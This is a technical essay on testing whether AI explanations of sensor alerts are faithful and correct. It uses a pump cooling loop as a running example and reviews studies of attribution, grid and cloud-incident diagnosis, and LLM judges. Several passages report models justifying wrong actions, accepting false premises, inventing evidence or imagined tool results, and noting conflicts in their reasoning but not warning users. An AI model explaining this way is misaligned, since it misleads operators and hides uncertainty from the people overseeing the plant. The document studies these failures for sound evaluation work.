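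When a model reasons in writing before it answers, an attribution method that measures only the direct influence of the readings on the verdict could miss a reading that mattered. For example, the model might read the flow value once, write that flow is 12 percent low, and base its verdict on that sentence. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, traced influence through the intermediate sentences as well. To test the attributions, they deleted sentences from the prompt, starting with those ranked most important, and measured how quickly the original output became less likely. On two tasks that required finding information, tracing gave better results in all 40 comparisons, by 11 percent on average.

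### Impossible readings and shared credit

Restoring flow to 100 L/min while leaving motor current at 19 A creates a combination of readings that the pump may never produce, because the two normally rise and fall together. A sum of squares doesn't account for this relationship, but a detector that has learned it might keep the alert on because the readings no longer fit together. The test would then wrongly suggest that flow hadn't mattered.

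One remedy is to restore related sensors as a group, or to use a complete set of readings from a similar, normal moment in the plant's history. Pan and colleagues' procedure avoids much of the problem by measuring how the estimate changes over small steps near observed data. Elrashid and colleagues' reproduced sound is also closer to normal operation than silence would be. However, autoencoders sometimes reproduce the anomaly too, and then the test changes the input too little.

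Correlated sensors also make it harder to assign credit for an alert. Suppose the loop has two flow meters, both reading low, and the detector raises an alert if either one is low. Restoring one reading to normal leaves the alert on, so testing the meters one at a time makes it look as if neither mattered. SHAP gives each meter half the credit. Restoring both readings clears the alert, and a message that cites either meter gives a real reason.

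Attributions are also uncertain. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) compared SHAP with LIME, which fits a simple model to the detector's behaviour around one case, on a credit-scoring system. The two methods' lists of the ten most important inputs shared eight, but with 17 inputs, two random lists would share about six. The agreement between their rankings (τ = 0.43) could have been due to chance. An explanation that fails a rank check against SHAP might therefore pass one against LIME. Rank errors should count for more when two attributions are far apart, as with flow's 36 and current's 4, than when they are nearly equal.

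Pratama and Tseng also describe a small language model whose explanation reversed three of the four signs it had been given. They partly blame unstable attributions, because income raised the predicted risk for about half of applicants and lowered it for the rest. Stable attributions could show the same pattern, since a low income can raise the risk and a high one can lower it.

Outputs also vary between runs, even at settings meant to prevent this. If a language model calls the same readings abnormal 90 percent of the time, a test that runs the model once before a change and once after will show the alert clearing 9 percent of the time, even if the change has no effect. Some explainers vary little. *NEURON* (2026), a system that explains clinical predictions, produced explanations with essentially the same factors in 30 repeated runs, though a stable explanation can still be unfaithful.

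### Can a model's account of itself be tested?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing faithfulness tests don't suit language models' explanations of their own answers. The same input can produce different answers and explanations. Removing a comma can change an answer, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the edited information mattered. A model may also ignore the input and answer from general knowledge, or refuse because the edited text looks strange.

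These objections matter little when the detector is a conventional program, which usually gives the same score for the same readings. For a language model, repeating the runs addresses the first objection but takes more computation. Control edits can address the second. A developer could write 88 L/min as 88.0 or list the sensors in a different order, then count a reading as influential only if restoring it changes the answers more than these edits do.

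On the third point, Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that if the answer stays the same without an input that the explanation cites, this can be evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. The example of the two flow meters shows why this evidence isn't conclusive.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measures whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne and colleagues object to artificial edits and to changing one concept at a time. They found that Matton and colleagues' method produced medically inconsistent patient records when applied to breast cancer data. For their own comparisons, Mayne and colleagues mostly use real records that differ from the original in at most two features.

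A second language model sees the first one's answer to the original case and predicts its answer to the new case, once without the explanation and once with it. If $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the two accuracies, the score is

$$NSG=\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0}.$$

An improvement from 70 to 79 percent gives 0.3, because the explanation removed 30 percent of the errors.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations raised the predictor models' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, giving scores of 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This is good evidence that the explanations contain some information about how the model decides. But for 5 to 15 percent of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictor models made wrong predictions.

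Each model answered each case only once, so some of those failures may be due to random variation. The averages also may not hold in a plant, since *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that faithfulness depends heavily on the model and the task.

A plant could run the same test on its own past sensor readings, using pairs of moments that differ in one or two sensors. If a language model attributed the 14:05 alert to outlet temperature, a reader would expect it to classify the readings as normal at a moment when temperature was 40 °C and flow was still 88 L/min. Running the model several times on those readings would show whether it does.

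## Does the explainer notice when the alert or the data is wrong?

Suppose the flow meter in the cooling loop sticks at 88 L/min while the true flow stays at 100. Motor current and outlet temperature are normal. The alert goes off, and an explainer writes that coolant flow has fallen to 88 L/min because of a blocked strainer. The log contains that reading, and changing it to 100 clears the alert, so the statement about flow passes both the data check and the intervention test. Neither would detect a wrong reading. The actual flow hasn't fallen, and the operator may take apart a working pump.

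A real blockage lowered the motor current along with the flow, but this time the current is a normal 20 A. A good explainer would point out the mismatch and suggest checking the meter.

### A question that assumes its answer

A prompt such as "Explain why the system raised this alert" presupposes that the system had a good reason. A model that follows the instruction will look for one, and language models often accept false assumptions. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into questions that assumed, with varying strength, that the claim was true. Models that reason before answering failed to reject 26 to 42 percent of the false claims. With the most insistent wording, the figure was 37 to 70 percent.

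That wording called for an article supporting the claim, so some of the models' agreement came from following the instruction. Similarly, a model asked to explain an alert may do so because of the request, without having judged the alert to be correct.

### The grid-demand audit

*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) tested explainers on a program that estimates Germany's electricity demand every hour and adjusts generation. The program combines each new reading with its previous estimate, so a surprising reading moves the estimate only part of the way toward that reading.

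At each step, a language model received the previous estimate, the new reading, the updated estimate, a forecast for the next hour and the program's action. The model was prompted to explain in one sentence why the program chose that action, focusing on "the practical grid implications, not the math". The explainers were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a version of Gemini.

Raval and colleagues added 600 MW to every reading for ten consecutive hours. The program's estimate drifted by up to 490 MW, about 0.9 percent of the grid's capacity. None of the 30 explanations pointed out a conflict between the readings and the earlier trend, called the reading suspect or recommended a check, any of which would have counted as a warning.

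In the tenth hour, the reading was 52,780 MW and the true demand was 52,180 MW. GPT-4o wrote that demand was above the forecast of 52,300 MW and called the increase in generation "a routine response to a near-term demand uptick". The explanation is faithful to the program, which acted on a high reading, but it is wrong about the true demand, which was below the forecast.

The explainers may not have had enough information to do better. They saw no earlier readings, and after the first hour the tampering had shifted the previous estimate. The forecast was an independent check, but its average error was 2,613 MW, so a reading 480 MW above it did not stand out.

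Raval and colleagues tested only one size of error and did not run a simple statistical detector on the same readings. They acknowledge that if such a detector had also missed the tampering, the result would be weak evidence about language models. They also defined a looser standard, under which any doubt about the reading would qualify as a warning, but did not report a count for it.

Zero warnings in 30 explanations doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. The upper end of the 95 percent Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, is

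$$\frac{z^2}{n+z^2}=\frac{3.84}{30+3.84}\approx 0.11,$$

where $n$ is the number of trials and $z=1.96$. The data would therefore be compatible with a warning rate of up to about 11 percent if the 30 explanations were independent. But they describe ten consecutive hours of a single incident, and three models read the same numbers. Counting one trial per model gives $n=3$ and an upper limit of 56 percent, and even those three trials share one incident.

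### Justifying a wrong action

In another test, Raval and colleagues chose, for each model, 20 cases in which the program had adjusted generation in the wrong direction. An action counted as wrong if demand then moved the opposite way and the program's next-best option would have adjusted generation in the direction demand moved. GPT-4o and Claude each justified the wrong action in 16 of 20 cases (80 percent), and Gemini did so in 19 (95 percent). The Wilson intervals, 58 to 92 percent and 76 to 99 percent, overlap too much to rank the models.

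In one case, the reading was 49,840 MW, the forecast was 50,210 MW and the program cut generation. Claude explained that the program was "anticipating a softer next-hour load". Raval and colleagues describe such explanations as numerically correct but poor at judging the action. But the forecast in the prompt was higher than the reading, so comparing Claude's claim of a softer load with those two numbers might have caught the problem without data from the next hour.

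The 80 to 95 percent range is hard to generalise from. In the prompt, Raval and colleagues presented the action as a deliberate choice and asked for a reason. They did not try a neutral question, such as whether the action fitted the data. All the cases came from about eight days, with no record of how they were selected, and the researchers formally defined a wrong action only after running the experiment. The largest possible adjustment was 5 MW on a grid of about 50,000 MW, so the actions were wrong in direction but practically harmless.

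GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus are also 2024 models, now several generations old. The audit shows that a common type of prompt can produce fluent justifications of bad decisions, but no operators took part, so we don't know whether anyone would have believed the explanations. Raval and colleagues suggest asking the model whether the action was justified, or making it compare the action with the next-best one, but they tested neither.

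### Inviting the model to disagree

The oil-well explainer described earlier had more opportunity to reject a wrong label, because its prompt asked whether a proposed fault label was valid. Lopes and colleagues report a precision of 91 percent, since 100 of the 110 labels the model accepted were right. However, 149 of the 187 proposed labels were right, so accepting all of them would have given a precision of 80 percent.

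Lopes and colleagues took the correct proposed labels from the dataset and picked the wrong ones at random, instead of using a working classifier's output. This may make the test easy, because a real classifier tends to confuse similar faults, and those mistakes should be harder to spot than random ones. Lopes and colleagues, however, call it a conservative test of the model's ability to reject errors.

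Precision also depends on how often the classifier is right. If only half of the proposed labels had been right, the model's acceptance rates of 67 percent for right labels and 26 percent for wrong ones would have given a precision of

$$\frac{0.5\times0.671}{0.5\times0.671+0.5\times0.263}\approx 0.72.$$

The model's rejections were less reliable than its acceptances. Almost two thirds of the labels it rejected were correct. The test included no data from normal operation, so it can't show whether the model would recognise a false alarm.

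A separate experiment tested whether the model would recognise faults as new after one or more fault types were removed from its reference list. It did so in 548 of 611 cases (90 percent). But all 611 cases involved removed fault types, so a model that called everything new would have scored 100 percent. For four of the seven fault types, the model typically described the event as a loss of data from sensors deep in the well. Those sensors often failed when the fault began, so the model may have been detecting missing data rather than an unfamiliar fault.

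### Language models above diagnostic tools

*When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) tested language models on a real classifier's mistakes. The main test had 150 runs of the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant, with 25 of normal operation and 25 of each of five faults. Seven language models from 2026 first diagnosed each run from a summary of the measurements. They then saw the same summary with a diagnosis from a conventional statistical classifier.

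Kim also asked the original question again without the specialist's diagnosis, to measure how often answers changed by chance. When a model had first answered correctly and the specialist was wrong, the model never gave the specialist's answer on the repeat, so chance is unlikely to explain the cases in which a model adopted that answer after seeing it.

On their own, the models were right in 64.7 percent of runs. With the specialist's diagnosis they were right in 77.4 percent, still below the specialist's own 83.3 percent. A model that always chose correctly between its first answer and the specialist's would have been right in 92.8 percent. The models failed mainly by rejecting good advice. They stayed wrong in 140 of the 295 cases in which only the specialist was right, and gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 99 in which only the model was right.

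The specialist wrongly reported a fault in 14 of the 25 normal runs. In 94 cases, a model had correctly answered "normal" before seeing one of these false alarms, and it kept that answer in 80 of them (85 percent). This result is much more encouraging than the grid audit's. These models had independent evidence about the plant and could answer "normal", but they were also much newer, so the prompt may not explain the difference.

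Resisting false alarms doesn't always show good judgement. Claude Opus 5.5 kept all 15 of its correct answers when the specialist was wrong, but adopted none of the 15 corrections it could have used. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 56 of 58 corrections but kept only 3 of 12 correct answers. Kim tried to improve the balance between keeping correct answers and adopting corrections by changing the prompt.

| Prompt | Overall accuracy | Corrections missed (of 295) | Correct answers lost (of 99) |
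|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements and specialist's diagnosis | 77.4% | 140 | 15 |
| Plus an instruction not to defer automatically | 76.1% | 161 | 6 |
| Plus the model's own earlier answer | 72.2% | 215 | 0 |

Each addition made the models more sceptical of both right and wrong advice. The original prompt described the specialist's diagnosis as something other than physical evidence, which may have encouraged the models to discount it. Kim scored only the diagnoses and asked for no explanations, so a model that rejected a false alarm might still have explained its decision badly if asked.

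### Building a test with false alarms and faulty sensors

A test that contains only real faults can't distinguish an explainer that checks the alert from one that accepts it without checking. Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues (2026) therefore included in *FaulT-Bench* 72 fault reports about computer networks they had verified were healthy. Three AI agents, which could run their own tests on the networks, wrongly reported a fault in 24, 16 and 11 percent of their completed runs. They often disproved the reported symptom but kept looking until they found something harmless, which they reported as the fault.

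The agents did worse when reports were vague. When a report confidently named a false cause, the agents reported a fault in 16 percent of completed runs. The figure rose to 35 percent when the reporter sounded unsure, and to 47 percent when the report also left out details such as device names and addresses. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a specific claim gives an agent something to refute. If the same is true of monitoring, an alert that gives the sensor and its value may be safer to explain than one that gives only an anomaly score.

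A small test set for the cooling loop could include these cases:

| Case | Flow (L/min) | Current (A) | Temperature (°C) | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked strainer | 88 | 19 | 41 | Report a restriction |
| Planned reduction in flow, recorded in the work log | 88 | 19 | 41 | Say that the change was planned |
| Stuck flow meter | 88 | 20 | 40 | Recommend checking the meter |
| Blocked strainer and faulty temperature sensor | 88 | 19 | 48 | Report the restriction and question the temperature |

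The first two cases have identical readings, so the explainer can tell them apart only if it has the work log. Developers should test it with the same information it will have in use.

Each corrupted case also needs a clean counterpart. *When Tools Lie* (2026), a study of AI agents solving mathematical problems, compares runs with correct and corrupted tool results and reports a "false-distrust rate", the share of valid results that an agent wrongly questions. For sensors, developers should vary the size of the error and run a simple program on the same readings. In the cooling loop, this program could flag any large drop in flow without a drop in current. If it catches errors that the explainer misses, the explainer failed to use information that was in the readings.

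### Scoring missed and needless warnings

The missed-warning rate is the share of false alerts or corrupted readings that the explainer accepts without comment. The needless-warning rate is the share of sound alerts and readings that it questions. If the oil-well model's rejections count as warnings, its missed-warning rate was 26 percent and its needless-warning rate was 33 percent, an average of about 30 percent. An explainer that always or never warned would average 50 percent.

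A plain average gives both errors equal weight, but they are rarely equally harmful. In Kim's experiment, the instruction not to defer saved 9 correct answers but caused 21 more missed corrections. On those counts, the instruction is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong diagnosis does at least 2.3 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

Reporting only one of the rates can hide serious harm. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes language models that reviewed computer security alerts and dismissed about 90 percent of the false ones. The models also dismissed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts about real attacks.

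The score should depend on the text the operator reads, because a model can notice a problem without reporting it. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents corrupted results from web searches and calculations. When agents used the corrupted content, only 4.2 percent of their final answers included a warning to the user. Yet in the calculation task, two of the models mentioned a conflict in their written reasoning in 88 and 96 percent of such cases.

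Evaluations should count missing answers separately from wrong ones. One of the agents that Tseng and colleagues tested gave no diagnosis in 49 percent of its runs with the vaguest reports, but its error rate leaves those runs out because it covers only completed runs.

Finally, developers should count separate incidents rather than individual messages. By the Wilson formula, an explainer would have to warn correctly in 35 out of 35 independent incidents to bring the upper limit on its missed-warning rate just below 10 percent.

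## Can the right diagnosis come with a wrong explanation?

An explainer that attributes every drop in coolant flow to a blocked strainer would have been right at 14:05, even if it had never read the motor current. A test that compares its diagnosis with the known fault would mark it correct. If it had also written that the current was low, that claim would have been true only by luck. The next drop might come from a stuck flow meter while the current is normal, and the same explanation would then be false.

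Research on cloud services offers the best evidence on this problem. An online shop may consist of dozens of small programs, called services, that send requests to one another, so a fault in one often causes errors in another. AI agents investigate by querying logs, alerts and settings, then name the faulty component and the type of fault. Researchers inject the faults and record every query, so they know both the right answer and what the agent looked at.

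*DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) gives an example from data processing. A dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because the exchange rates are a day old. Two agents correctly blame the table of exchange rates, but one inspected the rates and payments and traced them through to the revenue figure, while the other read only the dashboard figure and a log, then guessed. Both agents would get the same score if they were graded only on the cause they named.

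### What counts as enough evidence

In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built 754 cases covering 57 types of fault in two test applications, a shop with 11 services (OnlineBoutique) and a booking system with 41 (TrainTicket). They injected each fault into a running system, checked that it had taken effect, and saved what 12 diagnostic tools would return. The check was needed because such systems often work around a fault, and 46 of the 800 planned faults failed it. Every agent then investigated the same saved incidents but chose its own queries.

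The agent had to pick a component and a fault type from lists of allowed answers. Separately, annotators recorded the facts needed to confirm each fault. In one case, a currency service received no requests because its routing rule accepted only running copies labelled both "currencyservice" and "production", and the copies lacked the second label. The annotators listed four facts:

- $M_1$: no running copies are connected to the service.
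- $M_2$: the routing rule requires both labels.
- $M_3$: the running copies lack the "production" label.
- $M_4$: a configuration file shows both the rule and the copies' labels.

The evidence is complete when

$$M_1\wedge[M_4\vee(M_2\wedge M_3)]$$

is true, meaning that the agent has found $M_1$ and either $M_4$ or both $M_2$ and $M_3$. Scoring takes four steps:

1. Give each fact 1 if the agent retrieved a response that establishes it, and 0 otherwise. Different queries can establish the same fact.
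2. Where the formula says "and", take the mean of the parts.
3. Where it says "or", take the highest part.
4. The result is the milestone coverage. *Evidence closure* is 1 if coverage is 1, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that found only $M_1$ and $M_2$ would have a coverage of

$$\frac{1+\max\left(0,\frac{1+0}{2}\right)}{2}=0.75$$

and an evidence closure of 0, even if it named the right fault. Extra queries don't lower either score.

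The agents submitted only a component and a fault type, with no written explanation. Evidence closure therefore measures whether an agent had seen the evidence for a good explanation. It doesn't measure whether the agent used that evidence, or whether it would have reported it truthfully, which would require claim checking.

### Right answers without the evidence

GPT-5 named both the right component and the right fault in 68 percent of cases on each of the two applications, OnlineBoutique and TrainTicket. In 33.1 percent of all OnlineBoutique cases and 29.4 percent of all TrainTicket cases, it did so without evidence closure, meaning without collecting complete evidence, so nearly half of its correct diagnoses were unconfirmed. It collected complete evidence but gave a wrong diagnosis in only 3.9 and 1.5 percent of cases, compared with 21.7 and 18.1 percent for Qwen3-14B, a much smaller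 model.

These figures also make it possible to work out how often a diagnosis was right with and without closure.

| Model and application | Cases with closure | Right with closure | Right without closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OnlineBoutique | 39% | 90% | 54% |
| GPT-5, TrainTicket | 40% | 96% | 49% |
| Qwen3-14B, OnlineBoutique | 55% | 60% | 20% |
| Qwen3-14B, TrainTicket | 39% | 54% | 6% |

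Closure is a good sign that GPT-5's diagnosis is right, but its unconfirmed diagnoses are right only about half the time. Some of this difference must come from the faults, because some are harder both to confirm and to identify. On TrainTicket's hardest group, GPT-5 achieved closure in 2 percent of cases and never gave the right answer.

The annotators might have overlooked valid ways to confirm a fault, which would make the agents look worse than they were, so Wang and colleagues examined 100 correct but unconfirmed investigations by three models. In 73, the agent had stopped at a revealing error message or event without tracing it to its source. In 22, it had guessed from evidence that fitted more than one fault. Only 5 had established the cause in a way that the annotators had missed.

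The size of the gap depends on how much evidence the graders require. Kwok and colleagues call a correct answer unsupported only if the agent inspected less than half of the expected evidence. By that looser standard, an average of 18 percent of correct answers from seven commercial models were unsupported. They accept only one route to each answer, so some of those agents may have had good evidence of another kind. *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in 500 cases. Models named at least one correct service in 76.0 percent of the cases, but grounded it in a verified causal path in only 61.5 percent.

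The software around a model also affects how thoroughly it investigates. Wang and colleagues ran one model, GLM-5.1, first in a simple loop of reasoning and queries and then in Codex, a program for coding agents. On TrainTicket, the switch to Codex raised closure from 38 to 81 percent and accuracy from 55 to 67 percent, so tracking accuracy alone would have missed most of the improvement. The model also processed 58 percent more text in Codex.

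### Impossible routes and other reasoning failures

An agent can also gather evidence and reason badly from it. Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, tried to isolate the reasoning by simplifying the rest of the task. Each incident had one fault, and the models received a map of how the system's parts were connected, along with ready-made alerts instead of raw data. In some runs the models had to answer in one pass, in others they alternated reasoning with simple queries of the map, and in others they began with a plan. The experiment tested six openly available models on two cloud systems, for a total of 48,000 runs.

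In each run, a model gave three possible causes in order of likelihood, each with a justification and the route it claimed the fault had taken. A program checked whether every link in the route existed on the map. On one system, the smaller of two Qwen 3 models, working with queries, ranked the right component and fault first in 27 percent of runs, but its first route was possible in only 1 percent, so nearly all of its correct first answers must have come with an impossible route. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to the model rarely consulting the map. But when they put the whole map in the prompt, the model was right just as often, and only 13 percent of its routes were possible.

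By contrast, when Llama 3.3 worked from a plan, its first route was possible in 72 percent of runs, but its first answer was right in only 23 percent. Checking that a route is possible is also a weak test, because the fault may not have taken it. In the cooling loop, for example, water flows from the pump to the section cooled by the fans, but that doesn't mean a fan caused the alert.

To study the reasoning itself, Riddell and colleagues defined 16 types of failure from a sample of the models' records.

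| Group | Failures |
|---|---|
| Running the investigation | Keeping a belief after contrary evidence; treating imagined tool results as real; excessive speculation; repetition or stalling; arithmetic errors |
| Diagnosing systems | Misreading a measurement; blaming the part that reports a symptom; singling out one copy of a service without evidence; choosing evidence arbitrarily |
| General reasoning | Inventing evidence; getting events in the wrong order; asserting unsupported causal links; relying on insufficient evidence; fixing on one idea too early; logical fallacies; self-contradiction |

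GPT-5 then labelled the failures in 3,073 records. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of these, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.92. Each record contained about five types of failure on average.

The risk difference and relative risk measure how failures relate to wrong answers. Let $p_1$ be the share of answers that are correct when a failure is present and $p_0$ the share when it is absent. The risk difference is $p_1-p_0$ and the relative risk is $p_1/p_0$. If 20 percent of answers were correct in records with the failure and 40 percent in records without it, the risk difference would be −0.20 and the relative risk 0.5.

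Four failures were most clearly linked to wrong answers: settling on one idea too early, repetition or stalling, choosing evidence arbitrarily, and keeping a belief despite contrary evidence. When any of these was present, the rate of correct answers was at least 15 percentage points lower, a relative drop of at least 45 percent.

The findings on speculation and imagined tool results are harder to interpret. Both were associated with more correct answers when the models alternated reasoning with queries, but with far fewer when they worked from a plan. In the planned runs, most records with these failures also contained a software error, such as exceeding the limit on steps, so the labels may partly reflect runs that broke down.

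The other puzzling result is that relying on insufficient evidence and blaming the part that reports a symptom both appeared to make correct answers more likely. This result comes from the scoring, which counted a run as correct if any of its three answers was right and as flawed if any of them contained the failure. A model could give one well-supported correct answer and two weak ones, and the run would count as both correct and flawed. The study therefore doesn't show whether an answer with insufficient evidence is more likely to be wrong.

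All these links are correlations, and a hard incident could cause both bad reasoning and a wrong answer. The models were also weak, and stronger ones may fail in different ways. The best model included the right cause among its three answers in 36 percent of runs on one system and 9 percent on the other, compared with 6 and 0.4 percent for random guessing.

### How word overlap rewards a repeated symptom

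Engineers' incident reports state the cause in words, so a model's explanation can be scored by how closely its wording matches theirs. Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 public reports from five cloud services for *CloudIR-Bench*. They gave language models the title and a summary of each incident, leaving out any sentences that revealed the cause, and asked for the cause.

In one incident, customers couldn't attach files to support requests. In their report, the engineers attributed the problem to a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes requests among servers. The model answered that file uploads had failed, probably because of a problem with a "backend service, API, or database". This answer restated the symptom and offered three vague guesses, all wrong, but Tran and colleagues report that it scored highly.

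One of the scores, ROUGE-L, can be worked out by hand. It uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If that sequence has $L$ words and the texts have $m$ and $n$ words, the usual form of the score is

$$F=\frac{2L}{m+n}.$$

The engineers' explanation has 23 words. For comparison, the second row of the table scores an invented answer that gets the cause right.

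| Answer | Right cause? | Words | Longest shared sequence | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's | No | 39 | 8 | 0.26 |
| "Someone misconfigured the load balancer" | Yes | 5 | 3 | 0.21 |

The wrong answer gets the higher score. Its eight shared words are "file", "upload", "due", "to", "the", "service", "users" and "files". Most describe the symptom or are ordinary connecting words, and "service" matches only because it is part of the load balancer's name. A score of 0.26 is high for this test, where no model averaged more than 0.17 on any provider's reports.

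Tran and colleagues explain that engineers tend to write "A due to B", where A is the symptom and B is the cause. The summary already contains A, so a model can get much of the score by repeating it. An explainer in a plant could do the same by writing that coolant flow had fallen "due to a problem with the pump, valves or piping".

Using BERTScore to compare meaning did not solve the problem. Three of the models had average BERTScores between 78.8 and 82.0 out of 100, depending on the provider. Tran and colleagues checked 375 of these models' answers by hand and found that 99 (26 percent) were correct, and only 7 of those were precise.

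The models saw a summary of the symptoms but no system data, so they may have had little chance of finding the true cause. Often the honest answer would have been that the summary didn't reveal it. The models declined to name a cause in only 16 of the 375 answers, and the hand check counted those as incorrect. A fairer test for alerts would give models credit for recognising that the evidence is insufficient.

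### When is a shortcut good enough?

Wang and colleagues' benchmark deliberately withholds closure from an agent that hasn't directly verified the faulty part, because they argue that engineers should do so before they change anything. This seems unfair in some cases, since experts take shortcuts too. A technician who has cleaned the same strainer twenty times may go straight to it when flow and motor current fall together, without ruling out a partly closed valve. Most of the unconfirmed diagnoses that Wang and colleagues examined likewise rested on an error message or event that often does point to the right fault.

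Their own cases suggest that the answer depends on which fact is missing. In one, an agent correctly reported that a login service was using the wrong port to reach its database. The agent had seen the service fail to connect through port 34001 but never looked up the correct port, 3306, which an engineer would need to make the repair. In another, an agent correctly blamed a slow service on a delay in its code but never opened the code, which contained an instruction to wait three seconds. A network fault or an overloaded processor can also slow a service down. If one of those had been the cause, an engineer who trusted the agent could have spent hours searching a program that had nothing wrong with it.

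A third gap was less serious. An agent saw that a routing rule required the label "shipping_service" and that no running copies matched it, so it correctly inferred a mismatch. It hadn't checked the copies' actual label, which was "shippingservice", without the underscore. Anyone starting the repair would discover this almost at once.

The time and disruption involved in a repair also matter. If opening a strainer takes ten minutes and shows immediately whether it is blocked, the repair provides the missing check, and a wrong guess wastes little time. But a diagnosis that is right half the time is not good enough to justify shutting down the plant to replace the pump.

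The comparison with experts also holds only if their shortcuts are reliable and they know when they are guessing. A technician can say "it's probably the strainer, but I haven't looked at the valve". If an explainer presents guesses and confirmed diagnoses with the same confidence, the operator doesn't get that warning.

Developers could supply it without knowing the true fault. For each fault the explainer is allowed to name, they could list the facts that would confirm it, as the annotators did for the cloud cases. A program could then compare the list for the named fault with the log of what the explainer checked, and add any unchecked facts to the message: "Probably a blocked strainer. Position of suction valve not checked."

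## Can a language model grade the explanations?

Experts need time to list the facts that would confirm each fault and to read every explanation, so many developers use an LLM judge, a language model that grades explanations. A judge costs at most a few cents per explanation and can handle wording too loose for a program to check. Its grades are useful only if wrong explanations get lower ones.

### What the judge receives

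The developer writes a prompt containing the explanation, any supporting material and a rubric that says what each mark means. The judge usually writes some reasoning and then gives a mark, such as pass or fail, or a number from 1 to 5. Lan, Le and colleagues (2025), in *AXIS*, turn the judge's probabilities for the five marks into an average,

$$\bar{s}=\sum_{s=1}^{5}s\,p(s),$$

so a judge that gives a 70 percent probability to 4 and 30 percent to 5 produces a score of 4.3. The decimals reflect how the judge divides its probability between marks, and a judge can be confidently wrong.

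The supporting material matters most because it determines which errors the judge can detect. The table uses the two messages about the cooling loop. Message A gave a blocked strainer as the cause, while message B gave a fan as the cause and included a false temperature.

| Material supplied with the explanation | What the judge can check | Result for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| None | Clarity, structure, whether reasons are given | Both may pass |
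| Readings | Sensor, value, direction and time | B fails for reporting 48 °C, but A's strainer remains unconfirmed |
| True cause | Whether the diagnosis matches it | A passes and B fails, but a wrong flow value in A could go unnoticed |
| Reference explanation | Whether the two texts agree | Depends on whether the reference is right |

None of the judges discussed below received a detector's calculation, so none could grade faithfulness to the detector.

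### Grading a report without the alert data

Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026), in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, built a language model judge to grade the reports that security analysts write after investigating an alert about a possible cyberattack. The judge receives only the report's text and a checklist. The checklist draws on 13 published guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners, and its items include whether the report identifies a root cause and whether the analyst looked at past alerts.

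Five practitioners rated 50 reports, ten of them written by a language model, on 755 checklist items in all. A language model grading the reports with a simple prompt gave marks that were too high, while one with detailed instructions for each item was too harsh. The final system combined both approaches, and its marks correlated at about 0.6 with the practitioners' when it ran on GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

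In one report, an analyst attributed unusual network traffic to maintenance work. The simple judge scored the explanation 5 out of 5, while the combined system flagged that the report never linked the maintenance to that traffic. That feedback is useful to the analyst, but neither judge could determine whether the maintenance had caused the traffic.

The practitioners were in much the same position, because Okada and colleagues gave them only reports from sites they weren't responsible for. The correlation therefore measures agreement about how well a report is argued. All 40 real reports concluded that the alert was harmless, so the test also can't show how the judge would grade a well-argued report that dismissed a real attack.

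### Grading against the readings

*TSQueryBench* gave judges the raw data. It contains 500 artificial series of 100 to 500 values, 50 for each of ten types of question, such as whether there is a spike, whether the variability changes or which events came first. A program wrote three explanations of each series. The correct one used the true figures, the partly correct one had numbers off by up to 15 percent, and the incorrect one contained a false claim that the event was absent, elsewhere in the series or in the opposite direction.

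Six language models did three main tasks. They first wrote their own explanations, which a person marked. They then picked the best of the three prepared explanations (ranking), and finally labelled each of the 1,500 prepared explanations separately as correct, partly correct or incorrect (scoring). The scoring rubric covered patterns in the data, numerical accuracy, relevance, logic and unsupported claims.

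*TSQueryBench* concludes that models are much more reliable at judging explanations than at writing them. But the tasks have different chance levels. A guess will almost never produce a correct explanation, whereas a judge that guesses among three equally common labels will be right a third of the time. The last column of the table corrects the scoring accuracy $a$ for this with

$$\frac{a-\frac13}{1-\frac13},$$

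which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge.

| Model | Writing | Ranking | Scoring | Scoring, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.29 | −0.07 |

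Two of the six judges did no better than guessing. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy was 0.33 on four of the ten question types, the same as it would get by giving every explanation the same label. After the correction, three models are still clearly better at scoring explanations than at writing them, DeepSeek is slightly better, and the other two are worse.

Even Qwen, the best judge, was unreliable on some questions. Its scoring accuracy was 0.96 for spikes but 0.47 for the order of events and 0.45 for which of several spikes was largest. No model exceeded 0.61 on either of the last two. Operators often need to know the order of events to diagnose an alert.

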